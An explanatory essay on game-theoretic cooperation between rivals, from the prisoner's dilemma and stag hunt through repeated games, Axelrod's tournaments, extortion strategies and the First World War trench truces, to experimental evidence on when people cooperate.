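# Cooperation between adversaries: what game theory shows, and when it cannot be relied on

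## When is exploiting a rival not the best move?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. Its modern form dates from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and economists, military planners and computer scientists have since applied it to price wars, arms races and auctions. One of its central subjects is cooperation between adversaries, who dislike or distrust each other or want incompatible things. Adversaries sometimes do better by holding back than by taking all they can. Whether this is so depends mostly on the structure of the encounter, and much less on how hostile they are.

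In game theory, the participants are called players, and a player can be a person, a state, a firm or a computer program. A strategy is a player's complete plan for the encounter, including how it will respond to anything the other side might do. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about.

### One exchange, three games

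Suppose two hostile governments, North and South, each hold one of the other's spies. Each values keeping its captive at 1 and getting its own spy home at 2. They agree to release the captives at the same hour at two distant border crossings, so neither can wait to see what the other does. Cooperating means releasing the captive, which benefits both sides but requires some sacrifice from the side doing it. Defecting means keeping the captive and gaining at the other's expense. North's payoff comes first in each cell below.

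| | South cooperates | South defects |
|---|---|---|
| **North cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **North defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

North can work out its choice without knowing what South intends. If South releases its captive, North gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If South keeps its captive, North gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. South faces the same payoffs, so both keep their captives and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

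That outcome is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A government that released its captive while the other held on would drop from 1 to 0. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either side could move from 2 to 3 by keeping its captive.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The name comes from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker told psychologists at Stanford, in which a prosecutor tempts two arrested accomplices to confess against each other. The payoffs can vary as long as each player does best by defecting alone, followed by joint cooperation, joint defection, and cooperating alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) derives the same order from an ordinary exchange between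 two people who each own a cap and would rather have the other's. Any trade in which each party could take the other's goods without handing over its own has this form.

If the governments instead care only about coming out ahead of each other, and not about their agents, each one's payoff becomes its old payoff minus its rival's old payoff.

| | South cooperates | South defects |
|---|---|---|
| **North cooperates** | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
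| **North defects** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is now a zero-sum game. The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The two sides have nothing to gain by cooperating, because no cell is better for both than any other, and a joint release leaves both exactly where a joint refusal would. A government in this position has good reason to plan for the worst its rival can do, since the outcome that is worst for the government is best for its rival.

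The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma in a single payoff. In the fable, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can defect by leaving to catch a hare alone. In this example, a share of the stag is worth 2 and a hare is worth 1.

| | Second hunter cooperates | Second hunter defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
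| **First hunter defects** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects alone now gets 1, instead of the 3 it got in the prisoner's dilemma, so neither strategy dominates. A hunter should wait for the stag if it expects the other hunter to wait too, and otherwise take the hare. Joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria, but both players prefer joint cooperation.

A hunter's best choice therefore depends on how likely the other is to stay. If that probability is *p*, waiting is worth 2*p* on average and the hare is worth 1 for certain, so waiting is the better choice when *p* is above one half. The threshold is higher when the hare is worth more relative to the stag. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and the hare 3, so *p* has to exceed three quarters. Two hunters who would both prefer the stag can easily end up with hares because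 each thinks the other might not stay.

The belief that a rival will always exploit an opening is correct in the zero-sum game, because the rival has no other way to gain. It is also correct in the prisoner's dilemma if the players meet only once and nobody enforces their agreement, but it no longer follows if either condition is missing. If a guarantor took more than 1 from the payoff of any government that kept its captive, releasing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Governments that expect to swap captives again next year also have a reason to release them now, so that later swaps remain possible. In the stag hunt, the belief is wrong about motive. A hunter who leaves while his partner stays at his post gets 1 instead of 2, so a hunter who leaves does so out of caution rather than to exploit his partner.

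Some theorists think the stag hunt models real cooperation problems better than the prisoner's dilemma does. According to the encyclopedia, they object that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a true prisoner's dilemma, so the problem of reaching it would have no solution. The objection has some force, but it doesn't settle which game a given pair of rivals is in. Two states are in a stag hunt if each would most like neither to have a certain weapon, but in a prisoner's dilemma if each would most like to be the only one that has it. The two cases can look the same from the outside.

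### What enemies have in common

The economist Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that in nearly all real conflicts, including wars, the two sides' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Such conflicts are mixed-motive games, a class that includes the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. People tend to think of enemies as playing a zero-sum game, in which interests are completely opposed, but Schelling wrote that this is true only in a war of complete extermination.

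For Schelling, winning means gaining by the standard of one's own values, which is not the same as beating the adversary. A union that bankrupts the employer has not run a successful strike, and the most successful strike may be one that never takes place because the threat was enough. Two nuclear powers can disagree about everything else and still share an interest in not destroying each other. This gives them something to bargain over, either in open talks or tacitly, by occupying or leaving a piece of territory.

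A threat of massive destruction can deter an enemy only if it carries an implicit promise to spare the enemy if it complies. Otherwise the enemy has no reason to comply. Schelling inferred from this that a state with too great a capacity for surprise attack may give its enemy a reason to strike first, before being disarmed. In a zero-sum game, extra power to hurt the other side could not put a state at a disadvantage in this way.

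This was not obvious at the time. In his preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British defense minister who had been a leading Marxist economist in the 1930s. Strachey had always known that enemies might share some interests, but he had thought those interests could be separated from the conflict. He told Schelling he had not understood that a conflict could itself be non-zero-sum until he read the book.

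Schelling did not count conflicts, so his "most" is a judgment. Rivals do sometimes care about the gap between them. Two candidates for one seat are in a zero-sum game, and a state may reasonably worry about a neighbor's gains if a lead in wealth today could become a lead in weapons later. It can be hard to find out whether a particular rival wants gains for itself or a lead over its opponent, but Schelling's argument shows that we can't infer this from hostility alone.

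### Cooperation without friendship

Cooperation in this sense is an action, but it's easy to confuse with the feelings and beliefs that often accompany it, such as friendship. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described two neighboring farmers whose grain ripens a day apart. Each could save his harvest with the other's help, but each says he has "no kindness" for the other and leaves him to work alone, so both lose their crops. Hume blamed the loss on a lack of "mutual confidence and security". The farmers would not have to like each other to fix this, but the one who gets help today would need some reason to return it tomorrow.

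Trust, meaning an expectation that the other side will cooperate, can be decisive in the stag hunt, where a hunter who becomes confident enough in the other should stay. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it does not change the best move. If South will release its captive with probability *p*, North gets 2*p* on average by cooperating and 1 + 2*p* by defecting. The difference is 1 at every value of *p*, so even a government certain that its rival would cooperate would gain by keeping its captive.

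The players also don't need shared values to cooperate. The spy swap is worth making only because each side values its own agent more than the other side does. If both governments wanted the same captive, they couldn't make a deal. Unselfishness doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Payoffs can represent any goals, so two charities with different causes can face a prisoner's dilemma just as two thieves can.

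### A hundred rounds at RAND

In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher set out to see whether people really settle on the equilibrium. They worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had recruited mathematicians to think about military strategy, and they persuaded two colleagues to play the same game a hundred times in a row. The economist Armen Alchian played against the mathematician John Williams. The two communicated only through their moves, and the payoffs were in cents, with Alchian's first:

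| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Defection is the dominant strategy for both men, as in the standard matrix, although the payoffs favor Williams. If both had always defected, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents, compared with 50 cents and a dollar if both had always cooperated.

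Alchian and Williams cooperated far more often than the equilibrium allows. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78. Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993) gives their earnings as 40 and 65 cents. Together, these figures imply that both men cooperated in 60 of the hundred rounds and both defected in 14, while Alchian defected alone in 18 and Williams in 8.

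*Fairness vs Goodness* uses the comments each man logged to trace the lone defections to a dispute over how the gains were split. Williams saw early that both could gain and tried to hold Alchian to steady cooperation. Alchian came round more slowly, then objected that steady cooperation paid Williams twice as much as it paid him. He defected now and again to even out their earnings, and Williams punished him for it. Alchian complained, "He won't share", and Williams resolved to teach him "the hard way".

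Alchian had some grounds for defecting occasionally to even the score. Five rounds of unbroken cooperation paid him 2.5 cents and Williams 5. If he had instead defected alone in every fifth round, and Williams had tolerated it, each would have made 3 cents per five rounds, half a cent more for Alchian and two cents less for Williams. In a mixed-motive game like this one, the players agree that cooperating is better than fighting but still fight over the terms.

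Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the idea that people play equilibrium strategies. In *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood proposed adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory to predict what bargainers would pay each other. John Nash, who had defined the equilibrium concept, read a draft and disagreed. He wrote that the experiment was "one large multimove game" rather than a hundred separate games. A strategy in that larger game is a program for all hundred rounds, including reactions to the other player's earlier moves.

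Nash conceded that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium of a series with a known last round. But he called another pair of strategies, in which each man cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, "very nearly at equilibrium". Against an opponent who plays this way, a player does best to cooperate until the final round and then defect. Compared with cooperating throughout, this would have gained Alchian half a cent and Williams one cent over the entire series. Nash added that the pair could be a true equilibrium if the players did not know when the series would end.

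The last rounds fit Nash's reading rather well. Both men cooperated from round 83 to round 98, Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100, when no retaliation could follow. Still, Nash was commenting on results he had already seen, and one pair of clever colleagues playing for pennies is too little evidence to decide between his account and Flood and Dresher's. He also suggested how the experiment could have tested single encounters, by rotating the opponents and telling nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their interpretation. Roth notes that later experimenters have found the same pattern many times, with play far from the equilibrium but well short of full cooperation.

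### Two ways to misjudge a rival

One mistake people can make with rivals is to treat every conflict as zero-sum and assume that the other side will always exploit them. In a stag hunt, a player who acts on that assumption gives up the better outcome, and a partner who notices has good reason to do the same.

The opposite error is to rely on rivals to keep each other in check. Two sellers, for example, are often in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price high. If they expect to meet again, they can sustain that cooperation, just as two hostile governments can keep to their exchanges. The sellers then collude, and a buyer who counted on them to undercut each other pays more.

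## How can the prospect of meeting again make cooperation pay?

Suppose North and South expect to keep catching each other's spies and to arrange a swap every year for as long as they have diplomatic relations. Neither knows when relations will break down, but after each swap there is a fixed chance of another. Game theorists call this chance the continuation probability and write it as δ (delta). A government that keeps its captive still gains an extra 1 this year, but it can now lose all the later swaps.

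### What a broken exchange costs

The strategy that Nash described is usually called grim trigger. A player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. To see when it works, suppose South plays it and North is deciding whether to release its captive. Let T be the payoff from defecting alone, R the payoff from joint cooperation and P the payoff from joint defection. In the spy swap, T is 3, R is 2 and P is 1.

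If North always cooperates, it gets R this year. A swap will take place next year with probability δ, the year after with probability δ², and so on, so North's expected total is V = R + δR + δ²R + …. The terms after the first add up to δ times the whole series, so V = R + δV, and therefore V = R/(1 − δ).

If North defects now, it gets T once. South then defects in every later year, and North's best reply is to defect too, which gives it P a year. Those later years are worth δP/(1 − δ), so defecting is worth T + δP/(1 − δ) in total.

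Cooperation therefore holds if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ turns this into

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the spy swap the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2.

| δ | North always cooperates | North defects now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7 |

North gains 1 immediately by defecting but loses 1 in every swap that would have followed. When δ is 1/2, it can expect one more swap, so the gain and the loss cancel out. When δ is 0.8, it can expect four more, so it loses more than it gains. North can't improve on this by cooperating for a few years and defecting later, because with a constant δ it faces the same choice every year.

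Impatience has the same effect as a shorter future. A government that values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, and puts the chance of another swap at 80%, will act as if δ were 0.72. Two players in the same game can also need different values of δ to make cooperation worthwhile. If the RAND game between Alchian and Williams had had no fixed end, Alchian would have needed a δ of at least 1/2 and Williams at least 2/3, because Williams still earned half a cent a round when both defected and so had less to fear from a breakdown.

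### What patient players can sustain

A threat deters only if the other side expects the threatener to carry it out. Suppose South threatens to start a ruinous war if North keeps a captive. If North believes this, it releases the captive and South doesn't have to fight. This is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, since neither side gains by changing its strategy, but South would have no reason to start the war if North kept the captive.

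The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1975, which game theorists call subgame perfection. The players' strategies must be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if all goes well. Grim trigger passes this test because once each government expects the other to defect forever, defecting is the best it can do. It still has a weakness, though. After a defection, both governments would gain by forgetting the matter and starting again, and a government that counts on forgiveness has less reason to cooperate in the first place.

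Threats can sustain other outcomes besides cooperation in every round. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. It applies to average payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by some mixture of the outcomes in the matrix. They are individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure even if the other side did its worst. In the spy swap, a government can always secure 1 by keeping its captive.

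For two players, the theorem covers every feasible pair of discounted average payoffs that gives each player strictly more than it can secure alone. For each such pair, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those averages whenever δ is below 1 but close enough to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger is enough to prove this. The players follow a pattern that produces the payoffs, and if either departs from it, both defect forever.

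The pattern doesn't have to be fair. Suppose South releases its captive every year while North keeps its captive every fourth year. Over the long run, North gets about 2.25 a year and South about 1.5. South prefers this to the 1 a year it would get after a permanent breakdown, so the threat of one can hold it to these terms. At δ = 0.8 the threat is just strong enough, because even in the year when South is most tempted to quit, staying in is worth 7.29 and quitting is worth 7.

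Permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game at every value of δ. If each government expects the other never to release anyone, neither gains by releasing anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem implies an equilibrium for any frequency of joint cooperation, from never to always. It therefore shows that cooperation between patient rivals is possible but does not predict it.

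Repetition therefore leaves the two governments with something like a stag hunt. At δ = 0.8, two governments that both play grim trigger get 10 each, and two that always defect get 5 each. If one plays grim trigger and the other always defects, the first gets 4 and the defector gets 7, so each strategy is the best reply to itself.

### Tit for tat

Because there are so many equilibria, theory gives little guidance on how to treat a stranger. The political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for some by holding a tournament. In 1979 he invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs, and fourteen took part. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. In each round, a program scored 5 points for defecting alone, 3 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Two programs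 that always cooperated would therefore score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

The winner, tit for tat, was also the simplest entry. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, with 62 entries from six countries. This time each match ended at a random point, so that nobody could plan for the last round. Tit for tat won again, although every entrant knew it had won the first tournament.

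Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It was nice, never defecting first; it retaliated at once; it forgave as soon as the other player cooperated again; and its behavior was clear enough for others to work out. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores from the first tournament. The eight programs that Axelrod classed as nice took the first eight places, with average scores from 472 to 504, while the best of the others averaged 401.

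The table also shows the value of forgiveness. Grim trigger, entered under the name Friedman, came seventh. Against Downing, an entry that tended to test its opponents, tit for tat earned 597 points and grim trigger only 207, hardly more than it would have got by defecting throughout.

Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the other player has done so. It won Axelrod's tournament by collecting many points in matches that it tied or narrowly lost. Rapoport and colleagues found that if Axelrod had counted matches won instead of points, tit for tat would have come last and a program that averaged 328 points would have come first. The strategy is therefore useless to a player who only wants to finish ahead of its rival.

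Even by total points, tit for tat's victory depended on who else had entered. The order among the eight nice programs depended largely on how each fared against two of the seven other programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Rapoport and colleagues divided the fifteen programs into three groups, with the group winners meeting in a final, and replayed the tournament for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for tat won 11% of the time, behind programs labelled T&C with 30% and S&R with 25%. Nice programs still won 99.7% of these tournaments, so the evidence for being nice is much stronger than the evidence for tit for tat.

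The two most frequent winners may not have been entirely nice. Each beat tit for tat by 600 points to 595, exactly the score that results when a program cooperates for 198 rounds and then defects in the last two. Both seem to have exploited the match's known length.

Tit for tat has done worse in later tournaments. In the closest repetition of Axelrod's design, held for the twentieth anniversary of his book, it came fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *A new preprint* (2025) describes the largest tournament so far, in which the highest-placed strategy from Axelrod's second tournament came sixteenth. Nearly all of those above it were strategies that researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from its own scores. Such strategies are hard for anyone to understand, so their success counts against Axelrod's advice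 to be clear. But no strategy is best against every possible field, and these had trained on a library of known opponents, to which people tend to add strategies designed to beat those already there.

Tit for tat also has a theoretical flaw, because it generally fails Selten's test. Suppose one of two governments playing it somehow defects once. The other must then copy the defection, and the two take turns defecting. At δ = 0.8, this is worth 8.33 to the government that retaliates, but it could get 10 by letting the offense go, so it would not want to carry out its threat to retaliate.

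### Taking more than an equal share

A patient opponent does best against tit for tat by cooperating, which splits the gains equally. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some simple strategies can force an opponent into an unequal split, which most researchers had for decades assumed was impossible. They studied strategies whose probability of cooperating depends only on what happened in the previous round. Some of these fix a relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs that the opponent cannot change.

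The spy swap makes this easy to check, because a government's payoff is simply 1 if it keeps its captive plus 2 if its own spy comes home. Suppose North releases its captive with probability 5/7 whenever South released one the year before, and never releases it otherwise. If South releases in a fraction *y* of all years, North releases in a fraction 5*y*/7. The long-run averages are then:

- South: (1 − *y*) + 2 × 5*y*/7 = 1 + 3*y*/7
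- North: (1 − 5*y*/7) + 2*y* = 1 + 9*y*/7

Permanent defection would give each side an average of 1. Whatever South does, North's gain over that is three times South's. South's average still rises with *y*, so if North's strategy is fixed, South does best to release its captive every year. South then gets 10/7, or about 1.43, and North gets 16/7, or about 2.29, which is more than the 2 North would get if both always cooperated.

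Press and Dyson call this extortion. It is limited by the victim's need for some reason to cooperate. If North released its captive less than half the time after South cooperated, South would lose by cooperating and would stop. With a related strategy, North can fix South's average payoff. If North releases with probability 3/4 after South cooperates and 1/4 after South defects, South averages 1.5 whatever South does.

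How South should respond depends on whether North is still watching what South does. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that made small adjustments to raise its own score, without considering the extortioner's strategy. In every run, it ended up cooperating fully and the extortioner got the most it could, though they had no general proof that this must happen. An opponent who realizes that the extortioner could change its strategy can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. In the example above, South would lose 3/7 a year by refusing and North would lose 9/7, so South would be in a fairly strong position. If North has fixed its strategy and stopped watching, South only hurts itself by refusing.

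Extortioners also do badly against each other. If North and South both play the strategy above, each releases only 5/7 as often as the other, which is possible only if both frequencies are zero. People are easier to extort, at least by a machine. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that volunteers who knew they were playing a computer eventually cooperated with an extortionate program about as much as with a generous one.

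### The last round

None of this works if both sides know which meeting will be their last. Suppose the agreement between North and South expires after exactly ten swaps. In the tenth, neither government has future swaps to protect, so both keep their captives. Both can foresee this at the ninth swap, and nothing they do then can affect the tenth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it applies to a thousand rounds as well as to ten.

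Even an agreed upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to make defection the rational choice from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who can both work out that they will never make more than a trillion transactions. Reasoning backward from the trillionth, the shopkeeper should cheat the customer today. Nobody thinks like this, and the encyclopedia identifies an assumption that might explain why. The argument requires each player to remain certain that the other will reason their way to defection, even after the other has cooperated for many rounds.

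Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a little doubt about the other player can stop cooperation from unravelling. In their model, one player is almost sure that the other is selfish and rational, but allows a small chance that the other always plays tit for tat.

Suppose a hundred swaps remain and South thinks there is a 10% chance that North plays tit for tat. South could cooperate until North first defects, and then defect for good. If North plays tit for tat, this gives South 1 more per swap than permanent defection would, or 100 in total. If North is selfish, at worst North betrays South once, which leaves South 1 worse off. South's expected gain over joint defection is therefore at least 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9, even though North is probably selfish.

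A selfish North has its own reason to cooperate. The first time it makes a move that a tit for tat player would not make, South learns that it is selfish, and by backward induction both defect until the end. So as long as enough swaps remain, North does better to protect its reputation by imitating tit for tat.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs of the spy swap and a 10% doubt, their formula confines defection to the last 83 rounds, leaving aside equilibria that are worse for both players than some other equilibrium. This ensures little cooperation in a game of 100 rounds, but in a game of 10,000 it means cooperation more than 99% of the time. The true number may be much smaller. In one example, they expected defection only in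 the last round.

North will keep up the act even if South knows that North is selfish, as long as North isn't sure that South knows. South will pretend to believe it, because both do better that way.

The doubt has to be of the right kind. If South suspects that North simply enjoys mutual cooperation, but nobody doubts South, the only equilibrium is defection throughout. If each side suspects this of the other, cooperation becomes possible but is not guaranteed.

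*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also allows cooperation. Learning, however, can work against it. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and kept the fixed last round that Axelrod's best-known simulation had in effect removed. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but other strategies eventually exploited it and it died out. Rivals who want their cooperation to last would be wise not to agree on an end date.

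### Truces in the trenches

The most famous field case comes from the quieter parts of the Western Front in the First World War, where British and German soldiers often avoided killing each other for weeks, against their commanders' wishes. Axelrod, in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, analyzes these truces using a study by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions.

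Axelrod treats the two battalions facing each other as the players. Shooting to kill weakened an enemy who might attack next month, so it was the better choice in the short run whatever the other side did. But both battalions preferred a quiet sector to one where both took losses. In a mobile war they would have met once and moved on, but in the trenches they faced each other across a few hundred yards for long periods, which made δ close enough to 1 for cooperation to be worthwhile.

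Many truces began without anyone proposing them. Both armies brought up rations at about the same hour after dark, and neither fired while they did. Heavy rain stopped the fighting, and sometimes it did not start again when the weather cleared. Soldiers also made open agreements by shouting or signaling, but commanders could easily detect these. After the fraternizing at Christmas 1914, commanders court-martialed several soldiers and punished whole battalions. Open agreements became rare after that, but tacit ones were much harder to stop.

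The two sides communicated by how they fired, while to headquarters it looked like fighting. German snipers would shoot at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, to show what they could do to a man if they chose. The artillery fired at the same targets at the same times each day. One British gun went off so punctually at seven every evening that German soldiers set their watches by it, and a few crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* points out that repeatedly just missing a target kept the peace and also proved that the gunners had the range.

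Retaliation kept the truces going. One British officer wrote that his men used rifle grenades only when the Germans became especially noisy, because the Germans sent back three for every one. Battalions changed places about every eight days, so the men leaving explained the local understandings to the men arriving. The artillery threatened the truces because it was further back and had less to fear from reprisals. Infantrymen gave its forward observers food and asked them not to start trouble. Once, when a salvo landed among British troops during a truce, a German climbed onto his parapet to apologize and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery".

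The apology is hard to explain if payoffs are fixed. Axelrod concluded that cooperating had changed the payoffs by making the men care about each other's welfare. After cooperation broke down, the wish to avenge dead comrades changed the payoffs in the opposite direction.

The cooperation in the trenches was also not strictly tit for tat. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, objects that occasional attacks and reprisals continued throughout but did not escalate. Two tit for tat players would have kept answering each other's shots indefinitely, and players who returned three shots for one would have escalated. The soldiers' accounts look more like punishment for a limited time, followed by a return to normal. The folk theorem allows for such strategies, so the objection weakens the case for tit for tat more than the general idea that the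 prospect of meeting again kept the peace.

The statistician Andrew Gelman has argued that the soldiers were not in a prisoner's dilemma at all. A commenter on his post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010) replied that a soldier who met the enemy only once would have gained by shooting and going home to fame and money. This seems doubtful for most infantrymen, who risked return fire whenever they shot and could not go home afterwards. If they preferred to hold fire whatever the other side did, they needed no threats to make them do it. But the reprisals and the displays of marksmanship suggest that at least some soldiers thought the other side needed deterring.

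Their commanders were playing a different game. The Allies planned to wear Germany down, and since Germany would run out of men first, headquarters counted equal losses as a gain. For the generals on both sides, the war was close to zero-sum, and a truce that spared both battalions was worth nothing. The soldiers' cooperation looked like collusion to headquarters, because the men were sparing themselves at the expense of the war they were supposed to be fighting.

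For a long time the generals could do little about the truces, because they couldn't tell who was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land. This changed when headquarters began to order raids, in which between ten and two hundred men attacked an enemy trench. A raid produced either prisoners or casualties, which nobody could fake. Afterwards, the side that had been raided didn't know whether to expect more, and the raiders didn't know when or how the other side would hit back. Headquarters also decided the size of the reply, so local units could no longer let a quarrel die down. Hundreds of raids destroyed the truces, though according to Axelrod the British command hadn't set out to do this and had mainly wanted to show the French that it was doing its share.

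In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, the philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) question how much of this the theory explains. They call the trench truces arguably the best detailed application of the game to a real event, but think its success has been greatly overstated. They argue that a model explains an event only if it identifies causes, meaning factors that would have changed the outcome if they had been different. The raids come fairly close to a test of this kind. The same armies still faced each other in the same trenches, but the truces collapsed once the men could no longer answer restraint with restraint. However, the raids also killed people and gave the survivors a reason for revenge, so the test isn't clean.

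## What must rivals know about each other?

The first soldiers to hold their fire in the trenches could not know whether the enemy would do the same or take the chance to kill them. Once a truce had begun, they also had to tell a shot that broke it from one that had gone astray. Rivals who meet repeatedly usually have both problems. Game theorists call the first strategic uncertainty, in which rivals may know all the rules and payoffs but not which strategy the other side is playing. The second is poor monitoring, which means that a side cannot reliably observe what the other has done.

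### How sure a cooperator has to be

Suppose South thinks that North will either play grim trigger or defect every year, and South is choosing between the same two strategies. At δ = 0.8, playing grim trigger instead of always defecting gains South 3 if North also plays grim trigger (10 instead of 7) and loses it 1 if North always defects (4 instead of 5). If *p* is the probability that North plays grim trigger, cooperating is worthwhile for South when 3*p* ≥ 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be at least 1/4.

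At δ = 0.6 the two governments can expect fewer later swaps. Joint cooperation is then worth 5, and defecting against grim trigger is worth 4.5. South gains only 0.5 by cooperating with a cooperator and still loses 1 by cooperating with a defector, so *p* has to be at least 2/3 for South to cooperate. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both cases because δ is above 1/2, but at 0.6 a government that thinks its rival is equally likely to cooperate or defect should defect.

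To compare games with different payoffs, economists subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Joint defection is then worth 0 and joint cooperation 1, and two numbers describe the rest of the matrix:

- *g* = (T − R)/(R − P), the gain from defecting on a cooperator
- *ℓ* = (P − S)/(R − P), the loss from cooperating with a defector, where S is the payoff from cooperating alone

In the spy swap, both are 1. Against grim trigger, cooperating earns 1/(1 − δ) and defecting earns 1 + *g*, so cooperating is better by δ/(1 − δ) − *g*. Against a player who always defects, cooperating costs *ℓ* once, after which both defect. The expected gain and loss balance when the probability of meeting grim trigger is

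*p\** = *ℓ*/(*ℓ* + δ/(1 − δ) − *g*).

The condition for cooperation to be an equilibrium does not depend on *ℓ*, because in equilibrium each player is sure of the other's strategy. But *ℓ* matters a great deal to a player who isn't sure. If a government lost four times as much by releasing a captive for nothing, perhaps because the captive went home with secrets, *p\** at δ = 0.8 would rise from 0.25 to 0.57, though cooperation would still be an equilibrium for any δ of at least 1/2.

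The formula covers only two of the infinitely many strategies a rival might play, so it's a crude measure. Its main merit is that it predicts people's behavior fairly well.

### How people learn to cooperate

Experimenters can make a game's end uncertain by having a computer decide after each round, with a fixed and announced probability, whether there will be another. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play between 23 and 77 such games each, randomly re-paired for each one. A player earned 50 points for defecting alone, 25 if both defected and 12 for cooperating alone. Only δ and the payoff from joint cooperation differed between groups. The last column below gives the share of students who always defected, which researchers later estimated from the students' moves.

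| δ | Points for joint cooperation | *p\** | Always defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | none (not an equilibrium) | 91% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 66% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 49% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 0% |

Cooperation dwindled as the students gained experience where it was not an equilibrium. In the second and third rows it was an equilibrium, but most students still defected throughout. Students who always defected were rare only when *p\** was as low as about a quarter.

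The same two economists later pooled the data from 15 papers for *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016). The data covered 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, and included 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects. Nearly three quarters of the subjects came from papers that one or both economists had co-written, but they found the same main results in other people's data.

By their seventh game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round if cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14% if it was not. The rate was 56% in games where *p\** was at most one half, but it varied widely among them. In two of these games δ was 0.875, yet 86% of subjects cooperated in the one where *p\** was 0.05, and only about a third did in the other, where a much larger *ℓ* raised *p\** to 0.35.

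People also take time to respond to δ. For a game in which *g* and *ℓ* are both 1/2, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often subjects would cooperate in the first round:

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 49% | 62% |
| **Fifteenth game** | 20% | 81% |

This probably explains why the earliest experiments, in which people played only one game under each condition, found that the prospect of meeting again made little difference.

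People learn, among other things, what to expect from others. A subject whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating, usually with a different partner. If a group's beliefs start close to *p\**, luck in a few meetings could therefore send it toward lasting cooperation or defection.

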